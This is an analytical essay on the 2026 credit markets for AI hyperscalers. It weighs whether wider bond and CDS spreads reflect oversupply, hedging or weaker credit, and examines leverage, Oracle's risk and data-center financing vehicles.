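BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* estimates that the hyperscalers owe around 4% of investment-grade debt but have accounted for a third of new bonds with maturities of 30 years or more. J.P. Morgan Asset Management argues that US demand for such long corporate bonds is narrow. Europe has more pension funds that need them, and Alphabet's 100-year bond in sterling drew orders for nearly 10 times the amount on sale.

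The fund manager T. Rowe Price predicted in May, in a commentary carried by RSMR (2026), that new supply could exceed demand for long bonds and raise their extra yield relative to that of short ones. PIMCO, using data through May, found that this had already happened to the hyperscalers' bonds, and that the extra yield was largest at the maturities where they had sold most. It called the pattern a direct result of heavy issuance. That claim is a little too strong, because investors who doubt that AI will pay off would also want the most extra yield on the longest bonds, which leave the most time for things to go wrong.

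The strong demand for Aon's 30-year bond in September weakens this part of the argument, because buyers evidently had room for more interest rate risk when the borrower had nothing to do with AI. BNY adds that other companies have been avoiding long bonds because long-term rates are high. Investors who need long bonds therefore have fewer alternatives to the hyperscalers, which ought to help Amazon and Alphabet.

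### What research finds about supply and spreads

A similar borrowing boom took place in Europe between October 1999 and July 2001, when telecom companies added more than €175 billion of debt to the €60 billion they already had outstanding, largely to pay for mobile phone licenses. Newman and Rierson (2004), in *Illiquidity Spillovers*, measured how each new bond affected the spreads on other telecom companies' bonds. They controlled for changes in interest rates and in the companies' debt and share prices, so that they would not mistake the effect of bad news about a borrower for an effect of supply.

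Newman and Rierson estimate that Deutsche Telekom's €15.5 billion bond sale in June 2000 raised spreads across the telecom sector by about 10 basis points. The effect peaked on the day of the sale, not the day of the announcement, and then halved every 15 days. They attribute this to dealers, who take on part of a large new issue and need time to find long-term owners for it. While dealers hold those bonds, they want fewer similar ones, so the prices of similar bonds fall too.

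This explanation fits 2026 less well. BNY reports that dealers were net short of corporate bonds in August, meaning they had sold more than they owned. We would expect the opposite if they were stuck with unsold debt, but the figures cover all companies, so dealers could still have held many unsold AI bonds.

The timing also makes past sales an unlikely explanation for a premium of 37 basis points. If the effect of Alphabet's August 6 sale faded at the rate Newman and Rierson found, less than a quarter of it would have remained by September 22. If the sale had raised spreads by 10 basis points, only one or two would have been left. Most of the premium would therefore have to come from sales that investors still expected, as Erickson and Vontobel suggest.

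More recent research uses the money that savers put into mutual funds or take out of them. A fund that loses clients has to sell bonds whether or not it likes them, so economists can see how prices respond to a change in demand alone. Chaudhary, Fu and Li (2026), in *Corporate Bond Multipliers*, find that the answer depends on how many bonds the change affects:

| Demand falls by 1% for | Estimated fall in price |
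|---|---|
| a single bond | 0.06%, not distinguishable from zero |
| all bonds with the same rating and maturity | 0.3% |
| all bonds in a broad rating category | 3.94% |

A single bond's price barely moves because investors can easily replace the bond with a similar one, but a whole category is much harder to replace. The effects are larger for long bonds and disappear after about two quarters. Kubitza (2023) similarly finds that when insurers collect more premiums, they buy more bonds, which raises prices and lets companies borrow more cheaply.

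These estimates suggest that supply can substantially affect spreads. Suppose companies sell 10% more long double-A bonds than investors want at current prices. If that has the same effect as a 10% fall in demand, prices drop by about 3%, which widens the spread on a bond with a duration of 14 by about 21 basis points.

A glut of AI companies' bonds would raise yields on every long double-A bond. Chaudhary and colleagues find that the prices of close substitutes, such as Apple's and Google's 10-year bonds, move almost one for one. A glut of Google's bonds should therefore make Apple's cheaper too, and no AI premium would appear between them. Supply can create the premium only if investors treat AI builders as a separate group. They might do so because they limit how much they hold of any single company's debt. They might also fear that all AI investments could disappoint at once, but that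 is a worry about credit rather than supply.

### How the explanation holds up

If oversupply were the only cause of the premium, other companies' spreads would stay narrow, the cost of insuring hyperscalers against default would hold steady, and the premium would shrink when the hyperscalers stopped selling bonds.

Other companies' spreads did stay narrow. In August, BNY found investment-grade spreads close to their lowest since Covid, and a PIMCO analysis republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) showed that the hyperscalers alone had widened the index's spread since January. This rules out a general shortage of money for corporate bonds, but not worries about credit, which could also be confined to AI builders.

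The cost of insuring the hyperscalers' debt with credit default swaps had risen by mid-September. This is some evidence against the supply explanation, but the supply of bonds can also move swap prices. GlobalCapital's *Telecom Spreads Tighten After Deutsche Telekom Bond Rumors* describes a week in which investors feared that Deutsche Telekom would cancel a bond sale and bought existing telecom bonds instead. The cost of insuring Deutsche Telekom's debt fell from about 235 basis points to about 208. It fell by a similar amount for France Telecom and KPN, even though the cancellation would not have changed what either of them owed.

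The hyperscalers paused their US bond sales for 12 weeks after August 6, but the premium was still there halfway through, and the spread on Microsoft's old long bond widened in October. Supporters of the supply explanation can reply that investors knew the pause would end. A banker had told Bloomberg to expect $50 billion to $60 billion of new borrowing by hyperscalers and data center operators after Labor Day. Other AI borrowing also continued, and 凤凰网 lists a $63 billion deal that Broadcom arranged in one week of October to finance chips for Anthropic. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the supply explanation very hard to disprove, because wide spreads would then be consistent with both heavy sales and no sales.

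J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that hyperscalers' spreads had closely followed their free cash flow. This doesn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict it. A company with less free cash flow is financially weaker and also has to sell more bonds.

PIMCO's comparison of dollar and euro bonds better separates the effect of supply from doubts about credit. Amazon and Alphabet have sold bonds in both currencies and repay them from the same business, so doubts about their credit should affect both about equally. But by early August, the hyperscalers had added $120 billion of debt to the dollar index in 2026 and only €22 billion to the euro one. Their dollar bonds did worse than their euro bonds, and the gap had narrowed slightly but was still near its widest in months. Supply is the most natural explanation for that gap, though the comparison can't explain any widening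 that the dollar and euro bonds had in common.

Meta's first euro bond sale, in November, is evidence against this view. Alphabet had already borrowed heavily in euros and Meta not at all, so a glut should have let Meta pay less than Alphabet. Investors instead demanded 1.4 times as much extra yield from Meta as Alphabet had paid, though the two companies borrowed at different times, which may explain some of the difference.

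## The view that lenders see weaker borrowers

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks investors are charging the hyperscalers more because the companies have become riskier borrowers. He argued this in a mid-September 2026 Apollo post, *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story*, about the rising cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt with credit default swaps (CDS).

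Slok compared CDS prices for hyperscalers and banks. The two were almost equal in October 2025, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on Slok's figures, *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升*. By mid-September 2026, insuring a hyperscaler's debt cost about 60 basis points a year more than insuring a bank's. The price for banks had barely moved from around 40, so the price for hyperscalers must have averaged roughly 100.

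Slok used banks to test another explanation, hedging. A bank left with unsold bonds may buy CDS on the borrower until it sells them, which raises the price of CDS even if nobody thinks the borrower has become riskier. Slok argued that hedging should have raised the price of CDS on banks too, because banks issue more investment-grade bonds than any other industry. It hadn't, so he concluded, as quoted in Chief Investment Officer, that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals".

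Credit fundamentals are the factors that determine a company's ability to repay, such as its cash flow and debts. Slok expressed doubts about them in a July post, Apollo's *the market is asking questions* (2026), where he asked whether AI would bring in enough money to cover the cost of the capital before the chips and data centers lost their value. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* gives the forecast he thinks lenders are relying on, that the companies' operating cash flow will rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion.

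Other measures of CDS prices also rose, though their levels differ. A basket covering all five hyperscalers rose from 115 to 162 basis points in the months before August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), which argues against alarm. The research firm Bespoke's own index of CDS on the largest companies showed the cost rising steadily through the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026).

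Apollo lends to AI companies itself, so it has money at stake. *Round #46*, a newsletter on private lending by debtserious, discusses a $36 billion loan that Apollo and Blackstone made to Anthropic. A private lender can charge more on new loans when borrowing in the bond market becomes expensive, but it loses money if its existing borrowers get into trouble, so it is hard to say which way Apollo's lending would bias Slok.

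### From a CDS price to a chance of default

Suppose an investor insures $10 million of a hyperscaler's bonds at 100 basis points, or $100,000 a year. Traders usually assume that the bonds would still be worth 40 cents on the dollar if the company defaulted, so the seller of the insurance would pay the other 60%, or $6 million.

The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default, multiplied by $6 million, equals the $100,000 fee, which makes that chance 1.67%. Dividing the price of the CDS by the share of the debt that lenders would lose gives the same answer (1.00% ÷ 0.60). A company with a 1.67% chance of defaulting each year has about an 8% chance of defaulting within five years (1 − 0.9833⁵).

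The same method gives these results for the other prices:

| Borrower | CDS price (basis points) | Implied chance of default in a year | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, mid-September | 40 | 0.7% | 3% |
| Hyperscalers, mid-September | 100 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Meta, late October | 116 | 1.9% | 9% |
| Oracle, late October | 275 | 4.6% | 21% |

The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed loss. If Oracle's lenders would lose only 40% of their money in a default, the same 275 basis points would imply a 30% chance of default within five years, because the seller would collect the same fee for a smaller possible payout.

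These percentages are also too high to use as forecasts. Companies with double-A ratings have historically defaulted within five years well under 1% of the time, and few investors can think Meta's true figure is 9%. Sellers of CDS charge for bearing risk on top of expected losses, especially when many AI companies could get into trouble together. If sellers became more nervous about that, the price would rise even if the expected number of defaults stayed the same. CDS prices are safer to use for comparing borrowers, or following one borrower over time, than for estimating the probability of default.

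CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out AI chips, is an example of a borrower in real distress. In October, its CDS implied a chance of default above 60% within five years, according to The Economist, as quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Its five-year bond yielded 15%, up from 10% in July and about 10 percentage points more than a five-year Treasury. Assuming lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that gap implies a default chance of about 17% a year, which compounds to about 60% over five years.

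### Whether hedging explains the rise

Treasury & Risk (2026) reported in February that the banks behind hyperscaler deals had become significant buyers of default insurance on individual companies, known as credit default swaps (CDS). Matt McQueen of Bank of America said that banks expect to sell loans for data center projects within three months, but that it could take nine to 12. Until a bank sells the loan, it bears the risk, which it can reduce by buying CDS on the company behind the project.

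Banks also limit how much they lend to any one company, and insured loans count less toward that limit. Briefs' *Big Tech Borrowed $250 Billion For AI* (2026), a newsletter from May, says this is why insuring Meta's debt, at about 73 basis points, cost more than insuring the debt of companies rated four notches lower.

All this buying took place in a very small market. No CDS traded on Meta or Alphabet until November 2025, according to Oxford Law Blogs. Trading in contracts on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle reached $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier but less than many single bond sales. IFR, a trade publication, put all outstanding contracts at $915 million for Alphabet and $627 million for Meta. A bank that wanted to insure $300 million of loans backed by Meta's rent would have needed protection equal to nearly half of all outstanding Meta contracts.

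This seriously weakens Slok's comparison with banks. Banks have always borrowed heavily, so we wouldn't expect a surge in demand to insure their debt. Hyperscalers went from selling few bonds to selling a great many, and the market for insuring those bonds was new. If hedging alone were responsible, CDS prices would have risen for hyperscalers and stayed flat for banks, which is what happened. Slok's test rules out a broad increase in the cost of hedging new bonds, but not a shortage of insurance on five particular companies.

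Slok himself had pointed to supply two months earlier. Apollo's *cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026) reports that orders for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly $5 in February to less than $2 in July, and suggests that investors may need wider spreads to buy more. The same month, MUFG (2026) attributed the wider spreads on technology bonds to worries about supply, debt and uncertain returns on AI, and added that heavy hedging had reinforced the widening.

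Comparing CDS with bonds of the same company is a better test than Slok's. Someone who holds a bond and insures it with CDS has removed most of the default risk, so the price of the CDS should be close to the bond's spread. If hedging had pushed up the price of CDS and nothing else had changed, CDS would cost clearly more than the spread. An April post by S&P Global (2026) shows that Meta's CDS never cost more than the spread on its five-year bonds and at times cost up to 37 basis points less.

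By late October, Meta's CDS had risen to 116 basis points, close to the spread of around 110 that Meta paid on a five-year bond a few days later. Hedging may have helped raise CDS to the level of the bond spread, but it can't be the main reason for the premium, because bond buyers wanted about as much extra yield as CDS sellers did. This comparison doesn't show whether those buyers feared default or owned too many of Meta's bonds.

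Share prices are another possible check. Slok found that hyperscalers' shares had stopped following their CDS since the end of June, and he suggests that bond investors had noticed a danger that shareholders hadn't. But shareholders should be the first to suffer when a company becomes more likely to fail, so calm share prices in September were also a reason to suspect that hedging was moving the CDS. The evidence for Slok's view grew stronger in October, when worries about AI companies' ability to service their debts spread to the stock market and the Nasdaq fell back to its mid-May level.

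### Companies that spend more cash than they take in

Alphabet's third-quarter results, published on October 28, illustrate what worries lenders. Revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, cloud computing revenue doubled, and the company made a profit of $26.2 billion. But its free cash flow was negative $9.065 billion. It was the second negative quarter in a row, according to 정 (2026), *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*.

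A company can be profitable and still run short of cash because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years the company expects to use it. Alphabet paid a record $51.4 billion for data centers and equipment in the quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but only a small part of that counts against this year's profit. Lenders watch cash flow because a company pays its interest in cash.

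Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of the roughly $42.3 billion its operations brought in. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter. Together, these sales raised four and a half times what it needed to cover the shortfall. The share sales are good for bondholders, because shareholders only get paid after lenders do.

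The shortfall was also much larger than the $2.7 billion of negative free cash flow that analysts had forecast, according to 凤凰网, which adds that Alphabet's long-term debt had grown almost sixfold in a year. The shares fell by more than 10% after the announcement. Alphabet also wrote down the value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, which had little to do with AI spending or debt, and its operating profit rose by 30%.

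This evidence hardly supports calling Alphabet a weak borrower. Alphabet could have brought its free cash flow back to zero that quarter by cutting capital expenditure 18%, an option that a company whose operations lose money does not have. The cut would be difficult, because Alphabet has signed contracts for chips, power and buildings, and its managers think that falling behind in AI would cost them more than the interest. Lenders used to be repaid out of cash the company already had, but they now depend partly on what the new data centers will earn.

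Most of the other hyperscalers are in the same position. 鲍 cites FactSet's estimates of future free cash flow, which are -$30 billion for Amazon, -$25.7 billion for Meta and $33.4 billion for Microsoft. The figure listed for Alphabet is identical to Meta's, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Oracle's free cash flow was -$5.4 billion in its fiscal first quarter, from June to August 2026. This is a smaller shortfall than Alphabet's, but Oracle is a much smaller company.

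Lenders may not be able to see all of a company's debts, either. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said in October that the hyperscalers might have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). An investor who suspects this will want a higher yield from all of them, including any that have disclosed all their debt.

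### Oracle as the sharpest case

Oracle has about $125 billion of debt and the lowest credit rating of the five. In July 2026, S&P cut the rating to BBB-, one step above junk. By late October, insuring its debt cost more than twice as much as insuring Meta's.

The price of Oracle's five-year CDS had been climbing for a year. Syz Group's *the next black swan*, an investment blog, says it quadrupled to about 198 basis points after October 2025, so it started at around 50. In March, a research note by S&P Global (2026) put the price for an unnamed "Company A" at about 164 basis points at the end of February. The note compares the company with others rated BBB, so it was most likely Oracle. If so, the price rose by another 111 basis points by late October, and the implied chance of default within five years rose from about 13% to 21%.

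An oversupply of Oracle's own bonds does not explain that second rise well, because Oracle had told investors in February not to expect more bonds that year. Amazon sold far more bonds than Oracle over the year, yet investors remained comfortable with Amazon's credit. Banks were still trying to sell loans for data centers that Oracle had agreed to rent, so hedging may well have contributed to the rise.

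The timing of the moves supports Slok more directly. Oracle's CDS reached a record in July as traders considered what cheap Chinese AI models would do to the profits from renting out computing power, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). It rose again on September 24, after news that Oracle had reserved the right to delay lease payments on a data center in New Mexico. Both events gave investors a reason to think less of Oracle's business without adding to the supply of its bonds. In mid-October, investors were buying protection on Oracle and CoreWeave because of how much the two owed, according to DiMauro's *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (2026).

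Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, reports that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in late September. Part of that 23-cent discount reflects rising interest rates, which had lowered the value of long bonds generally, rather than investors' doubts about Oracle. Long-term Treasury yields were already at multiyear highs at the start of the month, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026).

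The two causes can be roughly separated. Oracle sold a 30-year bond in September 2025 with a coupon of 5.95%, when 30-year Treasuries yielded about 4.75%, so its spread was about 120 basis points. At a price of 77 cents, the same bond yields about 8.0%, a rise of 2.05 percentage points. (Another Oracle bond due in 2055, with a 6% coupon, gives nearly the same result.) *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026) gives a similar yield of 7.8% for Oracle's long bonds at the start of August.

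Microsoft's terms in late October imply that 30-year Treasuries yielded about 5.30%. If they yielded the same in late September, higher interest rates account for 0.55 percentage points of the rise in the bond's yield, and a wider spread accounts for the other 1.50. The increase in interest rates alone would have raised the yield to 6.50%, at which a 5.95% bond with 29 years left is worth about 93 cents on the dollar. Interest rates therefore explain about seven cents of the 23-cent fall in price, and the wider spread explains the other 16.

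Some of the wider spread has nothing to do with Oracle in particular. The average spread on Meta's bonds widened by about 45 basis points in a year, which gives a rough idea of what happened to AI builders with much better ratings. Subtracting that from Oracle's 150 leaves 105:

| Cause | Rise in yield (percentage points) | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Treasury yields | 0.55 | about 7 cents |
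| Wider spreads on AI builders' bonds, using Meta as a guide | 0.45 | about 5 cents |
| Wider spread specific to Oracle | 1.05 | about 11 cents |

The largest uncertainty is the Treasury yield on the day the bonds traded at 77 cents. If 30-year Treasuries yielded between 5.0% and 5.5%, interest rates explain three to 10 cents of the loss. Credit spreads explain more of the loss than interest rates do throughout that range.

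The 11 cents specific to Oracle also partly reflects the risk of forced selling, in addition to the risk of default. Funds limited to investment-grade bonds would have to sell if Oracle became junk, and investors will pay less today for a bond that others may soon be forced to sell. One more cut by S&P might not trigger these sales, because the main Bloomberg index uses the middle of the ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. But any further downgrade by S&P would put its rating of Oracle in junk territory, which is not true of Alphabet or Microsoft.

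## The view that the companies can afford the debt

Ally Betancourt, who heads US credit strategy at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, thinks worries about the quality of AI debt may be overblown. In a research note summarized by Chief Investment Officer, Betancourt argues that the companies behind much of this borrowing have investment-grade ratings, modest debts and growing profits. If that is right, investors are taking very little extra risk of default, and the extra yield rewards them for holding the bonds while their prices fluctuate.

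Matt Brill of Invesco broadly agrees that the companies can pay. He thinks yields on technology and AI debt "could present a generational opportunity", but he is keeping money in reserve because he expects the bonds to get cheaper.

Both firms have money at stake. Invesco's portfolios may hold the debt Brill writes about. JPMorgan helped sell Microsoft's bonds in October, and its asset management arm runs bond funds. Much of the published support for this view comes from different parts of JPMorgan, so the number of names overstates the number of independent opinions.

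### Debt and yearly earnings

According to Brill, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion. EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) is roughly what a business earns before it pays interest and taxes or replaces its equipment.

Lenders often compare a company's total debt with one year of its earnings, as a mortgage lender compares the size of a loan with the borrower's annual income. Debt divided by EBITDA is roughly the number of years a company would need to repay its debt if it spent its earnings on nothing else.

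Measured against earnings, the hyperscalers' new borrowing looks modest. They added $365 billion of debt while their yearly EBITDA rose by $323 billion, or about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of EBITDA. By comparison, investors lent eagerly to Aon, which Fitch expected to owe roughly four times its annual earnings after its takeover of USI.

Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, also said in early September that six large hyperscalers still had much less leverage than the investment-grade market as a whole. Her firm estimates that they could add about $1.5 trillion of debt without obvious strain, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). Interest on that debt would be about $83 billion a year at Microsoft's 10-year rate of 5.55%, or 14% of the $600 billion of operating cash flow in the forecast Slok described.

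A J.P. Morgan report from August gives a higher figure, $1.7 trillion, but for a different measure. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) describes it as the amount of debt the companies could sell before investors worried more about owning too much of it. The same report says hyperscalers' spreads widened because investors were pricing in faster borrowing, and that insurers had not yet reached their limits on individual companies. That is at odds with Loren Moran's remark that some institutions were nearing their limits, although Moran was not speaking only about insurers.

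### What EBITDA leaves out

EBITDA ignores capital expenditure, which matters a lot for a company that buys chips. If a company borrowed $50 billion for chips that would last five years and bring in $15 billion a year, its EBITDA would rise by $15 billion, and the new debt would be 3.3 times the added EBITDA. But the chips would lose $10 billion of value each year and interest at 5.5% would cost $2.8 billion, leaving a profit of only $2.2 billion.

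If better chips make the old ones worthless after three years, the yearly loss of value is $16.7 billion and the company loses money, but its EBITDA in those three years is the same. Some of the $323 billion increase in the hyperscalers' EBITDA comes from equipment they will have to replace, and Brill's comparison doesn't show how much.

The ratio also leaves out many leases and guarantees. In June, Microsoft had promised nearly 10 times as much in future lease payments as it owed in long-term debt. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers could be liable for slightly more than $4 trillion once commitments missing from their balance sheets are added to their debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is nearly seven years of their operating cash flow. Bonds make up less than half of what these companies have promised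 to pay, but not all of the rest should be treated as debt, because companies pay leases over many years and get the use of a data center in return.

### How far Oracle stands from the rest

Operating cash flow is a stricter measure than EBITDA because it is calculated after interest and tax. The table compares each company's operating cash flow with its debt.

| Company | Debt counted | Yearly operating cash flow | Debt ÷ cash flow |
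|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $98 billion | $169 billion | 0.6 |
| Meta | $80 billion | $131 billion | 0.6 |
| Amazon and Microsoft together | $185 billion | about $270 billion | 0.7 |
| Oracle | $129.5 billion | $32 billion | 4.0 |

The debt figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon include only the bonds they have sold since the autumn of 2025, so their true ratios are higher. But even if older bonds doubled their debt, their ratios would still be far below Oracle's. The cash flow figures for Alphabet and Meta are four times their third-quarter results, and Meta's result comes from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The figure for Amazon and Microsoft is a rough estimate, calculated by subtracting the other three companies' figures from the $600 billion total.

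According to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Oracle's total borrowings grew from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in the year to May 2026, and the company spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, far more than the $32 billion its operations brought in.

Oracle's next quarter looked much better. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports capital expenditure of $28.5 billion and free cash flow of -$5.4 billion, which implies that operations brought in about $23 billion in cash. That is more than three times Oracle's operating profit for the quarter, most likely because customers paid in advance. A lender shouldn't count on the same amount every quarter, since Oracle still has to supply the computing power those customers paid for.

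Another common test is interest cover, which is operating profit divided by interest expense. According to company accounts published by Google, Oracle earned $24.6 billion before unusual items and paid $5.1 billion of interest in the four quarters to August 2026, so its cover was 4.8. The ratio barely changed from quarter to quarter because profit grew as fast as the interest bill, which rose by 35%.

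Oracle's interest cover is better than one might expect of a company rated one step above junk, but interest cover is slow to show trouble because old bonds keep their original coupons. Oracle's interest bill is only about 4% of its debt, while its long bonds now yield around 8%. If Oracle had to pay 7% on all its debt, its interest would be $9.1 billion a year and its cover would fall to 2.7 times.

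Meta made an operating profit of $22.9 billion in the third quarter, before a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If Meta kept earning at that rate and paid 6% interest on its debt, it would have to owe about $320 billion before its interest cover fell to Oracle's level. With a settlement that large every quarter, the figure would be about $180 billion.

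Meta's income from interest and other investments, though, exceeded its interest costs by only $13 million in the quarter, a surplus almost 99% smaller than a year earlier, according to Who Reports Today's *META earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026).

### What the premium earns a patient buyer

At a premium of 37 basis points, $10 million of a hyperscaler's bonds earns $37,000 a year more than the same amount of an ordinary company's bonds. Over five years that comes to $185,000, or 1.85% of the investment, before compounding.

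An investor who buys a five-year bond and holds it to maturity can lose that gain only through default. If lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults, 1.85% covers an extra 3.1% chance of default over the five years. For double-A companies such as Alphabet and Meta, 3.1% is several times the historical default rate, and the buyer also receives the ordinary spread. This is the best argument for Betancourt's view.

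It is weaker for anyone who may have to sell early. The next table shows how much the premium would have to widen to cancel the extra income, assuming the ordinary company's spread stays the same.

| Bond bought | Sold after one year | Sold after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year | about 10 basis points | repaid in full unless the company defaults |
| 10-year | about 5 basis points | about 43 basis points |
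| 30-year | about 3 basis points | about 15 basis points |

A 10-year bond becomes safer to hold as time passes. After five years, the investor has collected five years of extra income and the bond has only five years left, so its price is less sensitive to changes in the spread. A 30-year bond still has 25 years left at that point, and its price is almost as sensitive as when the investor bought it.

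Hyperscalers' spreads have moved by this much in days. In one week of October, they widened by 12 basis points to 148, only 6 below their high for the year, according to J.P. Morgan figures in 华尔街见闻's *AI信贷悖论* (2026). If that widening lasted, and ordinary companies' spreads did not follow, it would take away about four-fifths of the extra income from holding a 30-year bond for five years. (J.P. Morgan's figure is higher than the 115 basis points that Goldman Sachs reported in September, probably in part because the two banks track different bonds.)

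A buyer who is right about the companies can also earn much more than $185,000. If the 37-point premium disappeared soon after the purchase, the price of a 10-year bond would rise by about 2.8%, and that of a 30-year bond by about 5%. J.P. Morgan Asset Management argues for this kind of trade, describing temporary increases in spreads as a chance to buy bonds from high-quality companies.

It is hard to know whether the widening is temporary. In October, J.P. Morgan thought the market might have overreacted. It noted that hyperscalers' spreads had peaked around their summer results and then narrowed, and suggested this could happen again. Alphabet then reported a much larger cash shortfall than analysts expected, and at the end of November Brill was still waiting for lower prices.

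J.P. Morgan also pointed out that the hyperscalers' average credit rating had risen slightly in 2026, even though they had added $117 billion of debt. But the average could have risen without any company's rating improving. If it is weighted by debt, it rises whenever Alphabet and Amazon sell bonds and Oracle doesn't. Oracle's rating fell in July.

### If AI revenue disappoints

The main objection to all these ratios is that they use past earnings. The companies are borrowing for data centers that have yet to earn much, and will repay investors over decades. PIMCO accepts that the hyperscalers started with strong balance sheets, but says rising capital expenditure and falling free cash flow suggest a shift toward borrowing. It adds that railroads and telecom companies overinvested even though their technologies transformed the economy.

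TS Lombard, a research firm, questions how much of today's AI revenue would survive a slowdown. It estimates that about 80% comes from capital spending circulating among AI companies. It also estimates that AI would need to bring in $2.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year by 2030 to justify the investment, and puts current revenue from businesses at about $200 billion.

The optimists also rely on forecasts. Brill cites a projection that the hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would make it 2.2 times as large. If their debt doubled over the same period, their ratio of debt to EBITDA would fall by about 9%. If EBITDA grew by 10% a year instead, the ratio would rise by half. The four stronger companies would still be well below Oracle's present ratio, but it would be hard to keep calling their leverage low.

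Supporters of the companies reply that most of their earnings come from older businesses. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Cloud computing accounted for about a quarter of Alphabet's revenue, and much of the rest came from advertising. These businesses would survive if customers bought less AI computing power. They aren't entirely separate from AI, which helps Meta and Alphabet choose which ads to show, but that use has already proved profitable.

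Oracle has less other income to rely on if AI disappoints. Renting out cloud infrastructure made up 38% of its revenue in the quarter to August, and that business had more than doubled in a year. John Queen of Capital Group told *Chief Investment Officer* that he avoids companies with a single source of revenue, because they would suffer most if AI fell short. Oracle still has a large software business, but it is getting closer to relying on a single source.

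The companies could also cut their spending. Michalitsianos, who manages a corporate bond fund at J.P. Morgan, told the investment site Trustnet that a hyperscaler that pulled back from AI would become more creditworthy because it would be spending much less, though its shareholders might suffer. He also expects that another hyperscaler would take over any data center space it gave up. That might work if a single company got into trouble, but it would not help if demand fell across the industry, because they would all have too much space at once.

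The argument about spending cuts is stronger for Meta than for Oracle. If Meta had halved its capital expenditure in the third quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $15 billion instead of -$2.1 billion. At that rate, it could repay the $80 billion of bonds it has sold since October 2025 in about 16 months, although contracts it has already signed would delay such a large cut. If Oracle had halved its capital expenditure in the year to May, it would have had about $4 billion left over. Repaying its $129.5 billion of debt at that rate would take about 31 years.

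## How data centers and chips are financed outside the companies' own bonds

Comparing a company's bonds with its cash flow leaves out the data centers and chips it uses but doesn't own. Another party borrows to buy or build them, and the AI company promises to pay rent. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle (SPV), whose lenders depend on the rent and the resale value of the building or chips.

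| Arrangement | Who borrows | Who owns the asset | Who pays for its use | Who loses if the payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned vehicle | an SPV set up by an investment fund | the fund and a technology company | the technology company | the owners, then the bondholders, less anything the tenant has guaranteed |
| Construction loan | a developer | the developer | the future tenant | the developer, then the banks |
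| Chip loan | a subsidiary of a cloud company | the subsidiary | the cloud company's customers | the cloud company, then the lenders |
| Securitization | an SPV that holds finished data centers | the SPV | the tenants | the owners, then junior investors, then senior ones |
| Guaranteed lease | a developer | the developer | a tenant with weak or unproven credit | the guarantor |

### Meta's Hyperion data center

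In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop the Hyperion campus that Meta was already building in Louisiana. According to Meta (2025), it contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The funds received 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, and each agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs.

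That money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for chips. In July 2026, Meta raised its planned investment in the campus to more than $50 billion, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

Blue Owl's funds raised most of their share through an SPV, which sold about $27 billion of bonds to PIMCO and other investors. The funds' 80% share of the development costs is only $21.6 billion. The remaining $5.4 billion is probably meant mainly to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. It would cover about three years of interest at the bonds' 6.58% yield.

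According to its quarterly report for January to March, Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year, and can renew the lease for up to 20 years in total (Meta, 2026). The funds' 80% share of the rent, about $2.5 billion a year, is almost exactly what the SPV would need to repay its bonds in equal yearly installments over 20 years if the venture had no other costs.

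Four years is a short lease for a site like this, since hyperscalers typically sign for at least 10, according to the property news site Bisnow. On the same installment plan, the SPV would still owe about $24 billion when Meta first had the right to leave. Few investors would buy a 24-year bond on those terms without further protection.

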